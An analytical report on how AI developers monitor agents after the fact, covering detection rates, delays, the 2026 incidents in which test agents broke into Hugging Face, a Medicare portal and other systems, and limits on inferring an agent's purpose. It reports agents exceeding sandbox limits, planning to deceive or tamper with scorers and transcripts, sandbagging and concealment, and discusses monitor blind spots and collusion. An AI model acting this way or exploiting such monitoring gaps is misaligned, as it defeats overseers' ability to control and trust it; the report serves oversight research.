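In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), the AI governance research centre GovAI examined how the two companies report on their offline monitoring, which reads an agent's actions after they have run. Both companies use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions a badly behaved agent might take. GovAI argues that outsiders still cannot assess how well either company's monitoring works. As far as GovAI knew, no other company had published anything about such monitoring.

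It criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often the monitor flags synthetic attacks but not how many of them pass the later filters and reach a person. In the invented pipeline above, this would be like publishing the 0.90 for the automatic filter without the 0.80 and 0.90 for the stages that follow.

OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every case that employees independently noticed, and others that they had not. GovAI replies that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. In a hypothetical set of 100 unsanctioned actions, 20 are blatant and 80 are subtle, and employees report ten of the blatant ones. A monitor that catches all the blatant actions and none of the subtle ones would flag the ten that employees reported and ten more, but its detection rate would be 20%.

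GovAI makes five recommendations, and they correspond closely to the terms of the product:

| Recommendation to companies | What outsiders would learn |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored in each type of deployment | Coverage, and where the gaps are |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review | The combined rate of the monitor and all later filters |
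| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | The reviewers' own detection rate |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | How much an agent could do in the meantime |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones | Whether the two detection figures apply outside the test |

The first three would let a reader multiply the probabilities of the stages together. The fifth is a condition on the second and third, and it is by far the hardest to meet.

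When the March figures came out, OpenAI staff faced a similar objection. A questioner said that agreement with employees was a low bar and asked how the monitor performed against behaviour designed to escape it. One staff member replied that an agent would first have to plan such behaviour, and expected the monitor to notice the planning because the company's models currently reason in ways that are easy to read and seem unable to control what their reasoning reveals. The staff member added that tougher testing of the monitor was a high priority.

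Monitoring an agent's chain of thought can help catch elaborate plots, as long as the chain of thought stays informative. It helps less when an agent misjudges its authority. If an agent that pays invoices mistakes a supplier's email for an approval, its reasoning contains no plan for a monitor to notice, but the payment is still unsanctioned.

Another person worried that publishing coverage rates might help future models avoid monitoring. The reply was that other companies seemed to be doing less, and that making monitoring an industry norm mattered more. That judgement is reasonable when the only figure published is a single percentage. GovAI's recommendations would require more detail, but a company can report the share of test cases that reach a reviewer without publishing the cases themselves.

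### What a test case can show

Suppose the monitoring service tests its pipeline with 200 constructed transcripts of unsanctioned actions and detects 180. The service has to write these cases itself or have a model produce them, because it cannot randomly sample all the unsanctioned actions it will meet when most have not happened yet. The 90% detection rate therefore depends on what the writers thought of, and may not be a good estimate of the rate in deployment.

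At the wholesaler, an obvious test case is a large payment to an unknown supplier with no invoice. The actual timber payment had a familiar supplier, a real order and a plausible reason for haste. A monitor could do very well on cases like the first and poorly on cases like the second. Constructed cases may also be simpler than real ones, with one clear violation in a short session, whereas a real violation may occur among hours of ordinary work. The choice of cases can greatly change the result. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that one monitor's miss rate on the same tasks ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on how the test cases were produced.

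Real cases avoid some of these problems, but the known ones may be easier to detect than those still hidden, because somebody has already discovered them. Known cases are also scarce. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on 52 cases, and even if those were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a deliberately insecure change to a program, throughout the agents' normal work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. This would test the whole pipeline under its real workload. Other fields already run similar tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens that airport staff watch, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results are known to the examiner but not to the laboratory.

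Such tests probably make a pipeline look better than it is, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. They would still fill a gap, since Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for the human reviewers who work behind AI monitors. A poor result would be informative despite this bias, because there is little reason to think that reviewers who miss half of the planted flaws do well on real ones.

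### When the monitor makes the agent's mistake

A monitor may share blind spots with the agent it checks, particularly if both use the same model. Suppose a timber supplier writes to an agent that pays invoices, "Your manager already agreed to this on the phone," and the agent accepts this as approval and pays. A monitor built on the same model may well accept it too. Collusion, in which the monitor recognises the violation but doesn't raise an alarm, is a separate possibility with a different remedy.

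A second monitor helps only by catching actions that the first one misses. Suppose two monitors each catch 90 of 100 unsanctioned actions when tested alone, and either can raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, the second should catch nine of the ten that the first missed, for a total of 99. If they miss mostly the same actions, the second might catch only two of the ten, for a total of 92. Their separate scores are the same in both cases, so the operator has to test the second monitor on the first one's misses to find out how much it adds.

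Shared weaknesses do no harm when the second reader sees only what the first has kept, as in the service's pipeline, because the second then discards nothing more. Readers with different weaknesses would miss more actions in that arrangement, although the same differences help when readers work side by side.

Critics raised the same-model problem with OpenAI too, and a staff member agreed that it was a concern and that the company needed to measure collusion. The staff member said that several monitors read every session, including some based on older models. The company relied mainly on its strongest model, partly because the misbehaviour it mostly saw was a fixation on completing the task. A stronger model should understand more of a long technical session. Adding older models is sensible, although models from one company may make similar errors because they may have learned from similar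 data. The most useful figure would be the number of cases that the older monitors catch and the newest one misses.

Checks that don't rely on a language model's judgement add more variety. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists several layers besides transcript review, including checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring and reports from outside users. Suppose the monitoring service detects 65% of unsanctioned payments, and the bank's own fraud checks independently detect 30%. Together they would detect about 75%, since the probability that both miss a payment is 0.35 × 0.70. If the bank catches only payments that the service also catches, the total stays at 65%.

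An agent that makes three unapproved payments to the same supplier, each with an independent 65% chance of detection, has a 96% chance of being caught at least once. But if the monitor missed the first payment because it misreads that supplier's emails, it will probably miss the other two for the same reason.

### How long detection takes

Pistillo and colleagues divide the time before an agent stops into three parts: from the action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. Detection delay covers the first two. In a case OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

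Detection took 18 minutes and the response took more than eight times as long. An agent that acts every 20 seconds could take 54 actions before anyone looked, then another 450 before the run ended. A monitor that flagged the behaviour instantly would have saved only 15 minutes. Giving the first reviewer the authority and a simple way to pause the agent while colleagues investigated would have helped more.

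A quoted delay also depends on when it is measured from. OpenAI's half hour appears to start at the end of a session, according to Pistillo and colleagues' reading of the public information. If the invoice agent makes an unapproved payment ten minutes into a six-hour session, a monitor that reads completed sessions could flag it more than six hours later and still meet the half-hour target. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days early in a deployment. When monitoring fails altogether, the delay can be much longer. An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress.

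An average detection delay can mislead because it leaves out undetected actions. A monitoring service might typically detect violations within 20 minutes but miss 35% of them. Reporting that it detects 40% within an hour, 60% within a day and 65% within a week would be more informative, because an operator could compare those figures with how long the damage stays reversible.

Delays also grow when many flags arrive at once. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 transcripts a week. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly two years. The company would surely assign more people and group similar cases, but it is unclear whether that would be enough while the agents were still producing new flags.

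Software could suspend an agent as soon as a monitor flags it, without waiting for a person. But because violations are rare, most of these suspensions would be mistaken. With 9 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, the service would halt about 1,100 sessions without a violation for every session with one. Automatic suspension is practical only for alarms that are usually right, such as one triggered by a transfer above the limit with no matching approval.

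### Choosing between blocking and later review

Later review is good enough if the operator can detect the action, respond and repair the damage while it is still repairable. A nightly check is too late for a transfer that the bank can recall for only a few hours, and a response that takes two and a half hours may be too late as well. Other actions, such as sending a confidential price list to a competitor, cannot be undone once taken. For these, later review can only help the company prevent a repeat and warn those affected.

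A hypothetical example shows how much this window matters. Ten agents at ten firms each make an unapproved transfer of €14,000. A blocking check that stops 70% of such transfers would save €98,000 of the €140,000. A later review that detects 65% within a day would save €91,000 if the bank can recall transfers for a day, and nothing if it can't. When recall is possible, the review saves nearly as much as the blocking check without delaying legitimate payments.

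Those hold-ups add up over a long task. Suppose a harmless task takes 41 tool calls, the median in Lee and colleagues' tests, and every call goes through Anthropic's two-step check. If the check's errors are independent, its 0.4% false-alarm rate would interrupt about 15% of such tasks at least once. The fast first filter alone would interrupt 97%. Anthropic therefore has good reason to exempt reading files and editing within the project, where a mistake is usually easy to undo.

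After a refusal, an agent can try another way, and Pistillo and colleagues note that agents do keep looking for workarounds. If a check stops each attempt with a probability of 0.83, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 43%. Claude Code's limit on the number of refusals in a session uses repeated refusals as evidence about the session, which a more accurate check could not do alone.

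Faster monitors would narrow the gap between the two methods. IT Brief Australia reports that a shorter delay could eventually let OpenAI's system check actions before they run. The monitoring service would still have to reread the invoice agent's session at night, after the evening report, to check whether the agent had told the finance manager the truth.

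## What did monitoring catch and miss in the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems several times. Both companies had records of what their agents did, but often took weeks or months to discover the break-ins. In all the cases described here, the agents were being trained or tested, not working for customers, and generally lacked the safeguards that the companies add to their public models.

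### OpenAI and Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in its research systems first wrote a file to an internal service that supplied them with software packages on 20 April. In May, agents began using the service as a message board, and by 26 May they had found a way through it to the internet, even though OpenAI had meant to block internet access. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI mentions no action that followed.

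On 27 June a security tool flagged a scan for open connections from inside the research network. Staff traced the scan to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. They may have seen the scan as part of the exercise, since ExploitGym asks agents to hack. But agents had gained administrator rights over the package service the day before, and OpenAI does not say whether the staff knew this.

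The agents then used the service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The crash led to another alert, and this time the responders found an administrator account that the agents had created. They shut the service down, rebuilt it, withdrew the password that the agents had shared and told the software's maker about the flaw. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response, who could have ordered a longer halt, still did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered.

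Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC unless stated otherwise). Early on Saturday 11 July they first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and the intrusion continued until 13 July. OpenAI describes no alert of its own during those days.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company uses an AI model to separate real warnings from the daily noise in its security data, and that several warnings taken together exposed the intrusion. The company had detected the intruder "earlier this week", which means within five days of the first access. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend alerts had been slower.

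Hugging Face then had more than 17,000 recorded events to read. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to an openly available model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, though such work would usually take days. Hugging Face still could not tell from the log whose agents had attacked it.

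OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual requests inside OpenAI's own systems. Nobody yet connected these with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from a company store and took control of a machine that ran the package service. On 20 July, after comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were behind the intrusion there. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists the week in which OpenAI did not know this among the main findings about the incident.

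The three alerts at OpenAI all came from tools that watch networks, accounts and services, not from monitors that read agents' reasoning. OpenAI had such monitors, but it had used them mainly on its staff's coding agents and much less on research work like these tests. Similarly, when Alibaba's researchers were training an agent called ROME, a firewall reportedly raised the first alarm. But security tools react to effects such as a scan or a crash, so they would have had little to react to if an agent had made a single quiet request through the same service.

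### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing. It claims that if its current system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

The agents wrote their plans openly in their chains of thought, including plans to deceive the automated scoring. OpenAI also has a separate model that reviews risky commands before an agent runs them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran this model on some of the incident's transcripts, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

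A day's warning would also have been enough to stop the tests before the breach. On 19 July, OpenAI stopped the tests five and a half hours after an alert. At that pace, an alert sent 24 hours before the breach would have left more than 18 hours to spare.

OpenAI does not explain how it arrived at the claim. If it replayed July's transcripts through the new monitor, it tested the monitor on a case its designers had already studied. OpenAI says it used hindsight to get better at finding the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident. The replay would also need to include harmless sessions, to measure false alarms. Agents taking ExploitGym routinely plan attacks because the test requires it, so a monitor that paged staff about every such plan would have caught the July agents, but staff would soon have stopped responding to its alerts.

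A fair test would run the monitor, with its settings fixed in advance, on every research session from June and July, including the harmless ones. OpenAI could then publish how many times the monitor would have paged staff before first paging them about the July agents. OpenAI could also test the monitor on incidents that played no part in its design, which may include the Medicare break-in.

A monitor that passed both tests might still not have prevented the breach, because on 27 June the on-call staff had an alert and a correct explanation of it, and they let the test run continue. OpenAI could check whether staff would now act differently by mixing the July alerts with false ones, showing them to people who don't know which are which, and counting how often they stop the run.

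A new rule at OpenAI deals with this failure more directly than the new monitor does. OpenAI expects paged staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied on 27 June, the staff would have had to pause the test, because they had confirmed that the alert was real.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic started searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which an agent could have reached the internet. Six of those runs, in three incidents, led to break-ins at three real organisations. Four of the six affected the same company.

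Almost all of the delay in detecting the incidents passed before anyone searched the transcripts. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the transcripts had been available for about three months when Anthropic's staff started looking. The staff found suspicious transcripts and stopped all cybersecurity tests on the first day, and had identified all three incidents by the second. They notified the organisations four days after stopping the tests.

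Anthropic had told the agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, and neither company knew. People who believe a test is sealed off have less reason to read its transcripts promptly. Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

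Some of the break-ins would have been easier for a monitor to recognise than others. In all four runs against the first company, the agent clearly stated in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real, and then carried on. A monitor reading that reasoning could have flagged the statement. In another incident, the agent considered whether it was about to carry out a real attack but decided that it was still in a simulation. A monitor with the same false information about internet access might well have reached the same conclusion.

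Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its account, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third. Later in the account, Anthropic says that the affected organisations had not detected the activity, but its evidence supports this for only two of them.

One outside system did catch part of an attack. An agent had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of software for the programming language Python, and PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the removal led anyone to the agent. Anthropic told PyPI about the incident after doing its own review.

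This search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The true rate could be higher if the search missed some. The number of incidents Anthropic knew of had grown to four by the time it later searched 481 million transcripts.

### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI gave an agent a research task on medical spending. When the agent did not get the data it sought from an Australian health institute's website, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent copied non-public statistics and internal files. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the statistics were aggregated and contained no personal information.

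Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government submitted to parliament. It uses Australian time, so it dates the break-in to 19 June rather than 18 June, the date in UTC.

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the break-in | 54 |
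| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the break-in during a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs. It informed the agency 29 days later. It sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, so nobody read it for nearly 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

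This incident had two detection delays. OpenAI, which could stop its agent, knew after 54 days at most. Services Australia, which alone could fix the vulnerability in its portal, did not know for 84 days. Even if a monitor had flagged the break-in within minutes, the portal would have stayed vulnerable for about a month if OpenAI had still waited 29 days to write to Services Australia.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the break-ins and for the company's response. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, explained the choice of address to a parliamentary committee in October. He said that staff had treated the break-in as a technical problem and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts, and he accepted that this had not been enough.

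### What emerged from October onwards

Kwon told the committee about another case, in which an OpenAI agent accessed a research database at the crime statistics office of New South Wales. By then, OpenAI was monitoring its tests in real time, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. Kwon said this allowed the company to inform the state government within 48 hours. Press accounts of his testimony do not make clear whether the 48 hours started at the break-in or at its discovery.

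This case and the one OpenAI disclosed in September are better evidence for its new monitoring than a replay of July's transcripts, because the alarm had to work on incidents nobody had yet studied. In the second case, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour and a person was reviewing it within 18 minutes. But both are successes that OpenAI chose to report, and any break-in the monitor missed would be absent from its account. The alarm also did not prevent the access in New South Wales.

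India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued a warning on 15 October. AI companies had told it that their agents had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations during research and testing, and had read business records that included personal data. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that none of the organisations had detected this. The agents had got in with credentials that the organisations had left exposed. Anyone who logs in with valid credentials can look like an ordinary user, which may be why nobody noticed.

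CERT-In did not name the companies. In The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, an unnamed senior official attributes the models to OpenAI and Anthropic and says the damage was fairly limited because the developers found the activity in time. The accounts don't give the dates of the break-ins, so we can't check how quickly the developers found them.

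Dave Orr, who is responsible for safeguards at Anthropic, told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of records for similar break-ins at Australian government sites and found none.

Australia's government also ordered a rapid review of the Medicare incident and accepted all 18 recommendations in November. One is to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within set deadlines. The government did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so the public still lacks an official account of why detection took so long.

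A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI took to write to Services Australia, but not the 54 days before it found the break-in. A deadline that starts only when a company discovers an incident also gives the company a reason not to look very hard. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* describes a letter in which the parliamentary committee's leaders also asked for a duty to track incidents and for independent safety audits with access to company systems.

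### Where detection failed

Very little of the delay came from a lack of records, since OpenAI and Anthropic both reconstructed months-old break-ins in detail from what they had stored. The false entries in some of OpenAI's transcripts do not seem to have caused the delay either, because the company found the activity through other signals.

Unread records explain much more, including the 54 days before OpenAI found the Medicare break-in and nearly all of the three months at Anthropic. Both companies started a broad search only after they had learned from the Hugging Face incident what to look for. With regular automated reading of the records, they might have found these cases much earlier, and it would have cost little compared with the tests.

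In other cases, monitoring picked up part of the activity but did not reveal what it was. PyPI's systems detected a harmful package, and OpenAI's on-call staff took what they saw for a noisy test. Reading more records would not have helped. PyPI had no way to learn that an AI agent had uploaded the package, and the on-call staff needed a clear statement of the test's limits to recognise that the agents had exceeded them.

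The most damaging failures came after someone had noticed a problem. An internal team at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access about six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, and responders had a correct explanation of the message board two weeks before the intrusion. Better detection would have added little to what they knew. OpenAI needed a rule requiring them to stop the agents, or a quick way for them to reach someone who would.

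Another part of the problem was that each company had records the other needed. For several days after 13 July, Hugging Face had a log of the attack but didn't know who was behind it, while OpenAI had the attackers' transcripts but didn't know there had been an attack.

### How far known cases speak for unknown ones

Nearly all these cases were discovered because a developer searched its own records. None of the organisations that the agents broke into in India noticed, nor did either of the two that Anthropic reached. Hugging Face was the exception, and it is a technology company that already used AI to sort its security warnings. A break-in that the developer misses will therefore probably stay unknown.

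Suppose developers find 60 of every 100 break-ins and victims independently notice 5%. Victims would then reveal only two of the 40 cases that developers missed, and 38 would remain hidden. The 60 is invented, and we can't work out the real figure from the known cases. To estimate how many break-ins developers miss, researchers would need a set of cases discovered some other way, and Hugging Face is the only clear example.

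The searches after July were also narrow, because both companies looked only for agents that had reached the internet or entered other organisations' systems. Such searches would not find an agent that stayed within its permitted systems and misreported its work, although Smyth and colleagues found such misreports to be common in their tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, read 122 runs closely and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. That is about 8% of runs, compared with Anthropic's one in 23,500. The two rates measure different things, since Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations and the institute counted unsanctioned actions of any kind. Even if the 122 runs were a random sample, there are so few that the institute's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. But reading every run in a set closely doesn't depend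 on an earlier filter having flagged the right ones.

It is also hard to draw conclusions about deployed agents. They may well misbehave less. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when agents ran with the instructions and software of its public products. But a business that deploys an agent may not keep complete transcripts, and it is unlikely to have a team that can search them. If the wholesaler's invoice agent had entered a supplier's system without permission in June, the wholesaler would probably never have started the kind of review that exposed the Medicare break-in. The absence of deployed agents from the table below is therefore weak evidence that they behaved well.

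| Case | Status of the agents | What was on record | Who noticed first | Detection delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access at OpenAI, April to early July | Training and tests, public safeguards off | Files on the package service, transcripts | An internal team, in late May | About two weeks from the first message | No known action in May; the test continued after the alert of 27 June; service rebuilt after 5 July |
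| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Test, public safeguards off | Hugging Face's security logs, OpenAI's transcripts | Hugging Face | Up to 5 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | Hugging Face removed the intruder; OpenAI stopped the tests |
| Anthropic's three incidents, from April | Tests, public safeguards off | Transcripts | Anthropic, in a retrospective review | Up to about 3 months | Tests stopped the same day; organisations notified four days later |
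| Medicare portal, 19 June (Australian time) | Training or test, public safeguards off | OpenAI's records of its runs | OpenAI, in a retrospective review | Up to 54 days for OpenAI, 84 for the agency | Email to a public inbox, apology, government review |
| OpenAI run disclosed in September | Internal run | The monitored session | OpenAI's monitor | 18 minutes | Run stopped two and a half hours later |
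| New South Wales crime statistics, reported in October | Internal run with real-time monitoring | Internet use during the run | OpenAI's alarm, by its own account | Not published | State government told within 48 hours |
| Indian organisations, dates not published | Research and tests | Developers' records | The developers, in internal reviews | Not published | National warning on 15 October |

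## Can a monitor tell a covert purpose from an ordinary one?

The agents in these incidents entered systems without permission, so a complete record of their actions was enough to establish a violation. The record was often not enough to determine why they did it. An operator needs to know the reason to tell a mistake from a deliberate breach and to judge what the agent might do next.

### Rules about actions

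"Never pay more than €10,000 without prior approval" is what computer scientists call a safety property, a rule that something bad never happens. If the invoice agent breaks it, the breach appears at a definite point in the record, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. A monitor that reads the payments and approvals in order can detect the breach as soon as the agent orders the transfer.

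"The agent eventually reports every booking error" is a liveness property, a rule that something good must happen at some point. The agent booked the €900 repair bill under furniture stock in March. If it has not reported the error by June, it has not broken the rule, because it could still report the error in July. The same is true however long the finance manager waits.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes monitors that watch a program's steps and can stop the program, but have no information about what it will do next or might have done instead. Such a monitor has to judge each run on its own. Since a run may end at any moment, the monitor can't allow bad steps in the hope that later ones will correct them. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Every rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can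 enforce only safety properties, however well it is designed.

A deadline lets the finance manager check the rule about booking errors. If the agent must report each error by 18:00 the same day, a record that shows an error and no report by then proves a breach. Schneider gives a similar example from computer services. A finite record cannot show that a service has denied a user access forever, but it can show that the user has waited longer than a fixed maximum.

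The new rule is still easier to check than to enforce. Stopping the agent at 17:59 would not produce the report, and the monitor can't stop the clock. Schneider's result is therefore an upper limit, because even some safety properties are beyond a monitor that can only halt the program. A monitor that could send the missing report itself would fall outside his result and could enforce more. With either monitor, a person or program must first recognise the booking as an error, which requires checking the invoice as well as the accounts.

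### Questions that one run cannot settle

Suppose the wholesaler also lets the agent negotiate timber orders by email. A confidential file contains the highest price the company will pay, €15,000, and the agent offers a supplier €14,000. The finance manager wants to know whether the confidential figure influenced the offer, because a supplier who studied several such offers might work out the company's limit. The log shows that the agent opened the file and then made the offer, but the agent might have offered €14,000 even if it hadn't seen the figure.

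Whether the figure had any influence depends on what the agent would have offered if the file had contained a different one. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such questions. An ordinary rule about runs classifies each run as acceptable or unacceptable, and a system obeys the rule if all its possible runs are acceptable. A hyperproperty instead classifies whole systems, each described by the complete set of runs it could produce. The rule that confidential data must not influence an offer is a hyperproperty. An agent that uses the file and one that ignores it could both produce the same €14,000 run, so observing that run can't in general show whether the agent used the file.

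Two runs may be enough to prove a violation. If an agent always behaves the same way in the same situation, an investigator can run it twice, changing only the confidential figure, and see whether the offers differ. Identical offers would prove much less, since another value for that figure might have changed the offer. Clarkson and Schneider describe an observer who can reset a system and rerun it. They prove that if at most *k* runs are always enough to expose a violation, the rule becomes an ordinary safety property of *k* copies running side by side. An investigator with two copies can therefore detect violations that a monitor watching one copy can't.

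Agents built on language models usually don't behave the same way every time, because the models choose their words partly at random. Two offers may therefore differ by chance, so the investigator needs many runs with each figure. Suppose the agent offers at least €14,000 in 6 of 30 runs when the file contains €15,000, and in 18 of 30 when it contains €18,000. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so the figure almost certainly influences the agent's offers. But this doesn't prove that the figure influenced the offer the supplier actually received.

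The wholesaler could avoid the question by enforcing a stricter rule. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send anything after it has read a file, and a monitor for this only has to track whether the program has read one. The wholesaler could similarly bar its agent from emailing suppliers in any session where it has opened the price file. As long as the agent carries nothing over between sessions, the confidential figure can't reach its emails. However, the monitor will also block many harmless messages.

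### The same payment for two reasons

For example, an agent might pay a €6,000 timber invoice on Monday, four days before it is due. The invoice is genuine, matches an order and falls within the agent's limit, and the company lets the agent pay on any day before the due date. The supplier offers a discount for payment by Monday, which would be a good reason to pay then. But the agent had also overlooked the invoice for three weeks, and the supplier has written that it will phone the finance manager on Tuesday if the money has not arrived. If the agent pays on Monday to keep the manager from learning of its mistake, it has a covert purpose, even though the payment is authorised.

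The amount, payee, login and time are identical in both cases. A rule based only on the agent's actions must allow both payments or block both, and blocking them would make no sense because the company owes the money. The difference still matters to the finance manager, because an agent that wanted the discount will probably ask for approval when the next invoice is for €14,000, while an agent that wanted to avoid discovery might not.

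Here too, she could compare runs by having a test copy of the agent handle the same Monday with and without a message showing that she already knows about the overlooked invoice. With the message, paying early would hide nothing. If the agent pays early in 26 of 30 runs without the message and in 10 of 30 with it, concealment probably explains much of the early payment. The test requires the same model version and a full copy of the mailbox, and the agent must not behave differently because it has noticed the test. Even then, the result describes a tendency, and the agent might have made the actual payment early anyway.

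AI companies face the same difficulty with a model that does badly in a test of dangerous abilities. It may lack the ability, or it may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September, acknowledges that a monitor would struggle to tell these apart conclusively from actions alone. OpenAI is more confident about highly destructive actions, which its tests suggest are often incriminating enough by themselves. For example, a monitor can raise the alarm about an agent deleting a company's backups before anyone has established its purpose.

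### Why an agent might write down its real reason

The chain of thought is the most obvious place to look for a purpose. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gives two reasons why it may be informative.

Models need written reasoning to solve hard problems. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes upwards through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the tokens the model has written, so a long series of steps, each depending on the last, must pass through the text at some point. People can usually understand that text because models learn from human writing.

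The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning from habit, even when they don't need to. Developers have also largely rewarded models for their final results and not for how their reasoning looks, so training has put less pressure on the reasoning to seem innocent than on the answers. Korbak and colleagues quote the kind of statement that results: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A bank record might show an ordinary, authorised transfer, but the finance manager would learn from that sentence that an outsider had been directing her agent.

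The need to reason in text is more reliable than the habit of doing so, but it offers the wholesaler little protection. A long campaign of sabotage takes planning, but an agent can decide to pay an invoice on Monday in a step or two, so for decisions like that the monitor depends on the agent's habit of explaining itself. Korbak and colleagues also accept that, on a hard task, a model could write out harmless reasoning and omit the incriminating part. They warn against treating a clean chain of thought as strong evidence of safety when the task did not require written reasoning.

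They also considered the opportunity fragile, because ordinary development decisions could end it. As companies train models harder on results alone, the reasoning may drift away from readable English. If they reward short or inoffensive reasoning, a model may learn to leave out considerations that still affect what it does. Rewarding good-looking answers can have a similar effect, since the same parameters produce the answers and the reasoning. Even using a monitor to find and fix faults in training could, over many rounds, favour models whose faults the monitor does not detect. New designs might let models reason at length internally, without producing any text.

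### What the July agents wrote

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much reasoning text can help a monitor identify an agent's purpose. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for models, datasets and solutions relevant to their test tasks. Wijk and colleagues, who had the raw chains of thought, conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. A list of downloaded files would be consistent with either account.

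The reasoning supports the second one. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible by the permitted method, and they had worked out how to produce the answer that was supposed to prove success, so solutions would have been little use to them. But they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. No such scorer was running, so someone who saw only the record of their actions would have had little reason to suspect that they were trying to deceive one.

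The agents were often explicit about this aim, and at least 20% of those in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Agents also realised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway. That realisation rules out a simple misunderstanding of their authority, which their actions alone could not have ruled out.

The agents may have written so freely in their reasoning because they didn't expect anyone to read it. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents that wanted to alter the record of their actions seemed uninterested in altering the record of their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript would have seen both. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" If that belief explains why they wrote so freely, later models that know companies monitor their reasoning may be less open.

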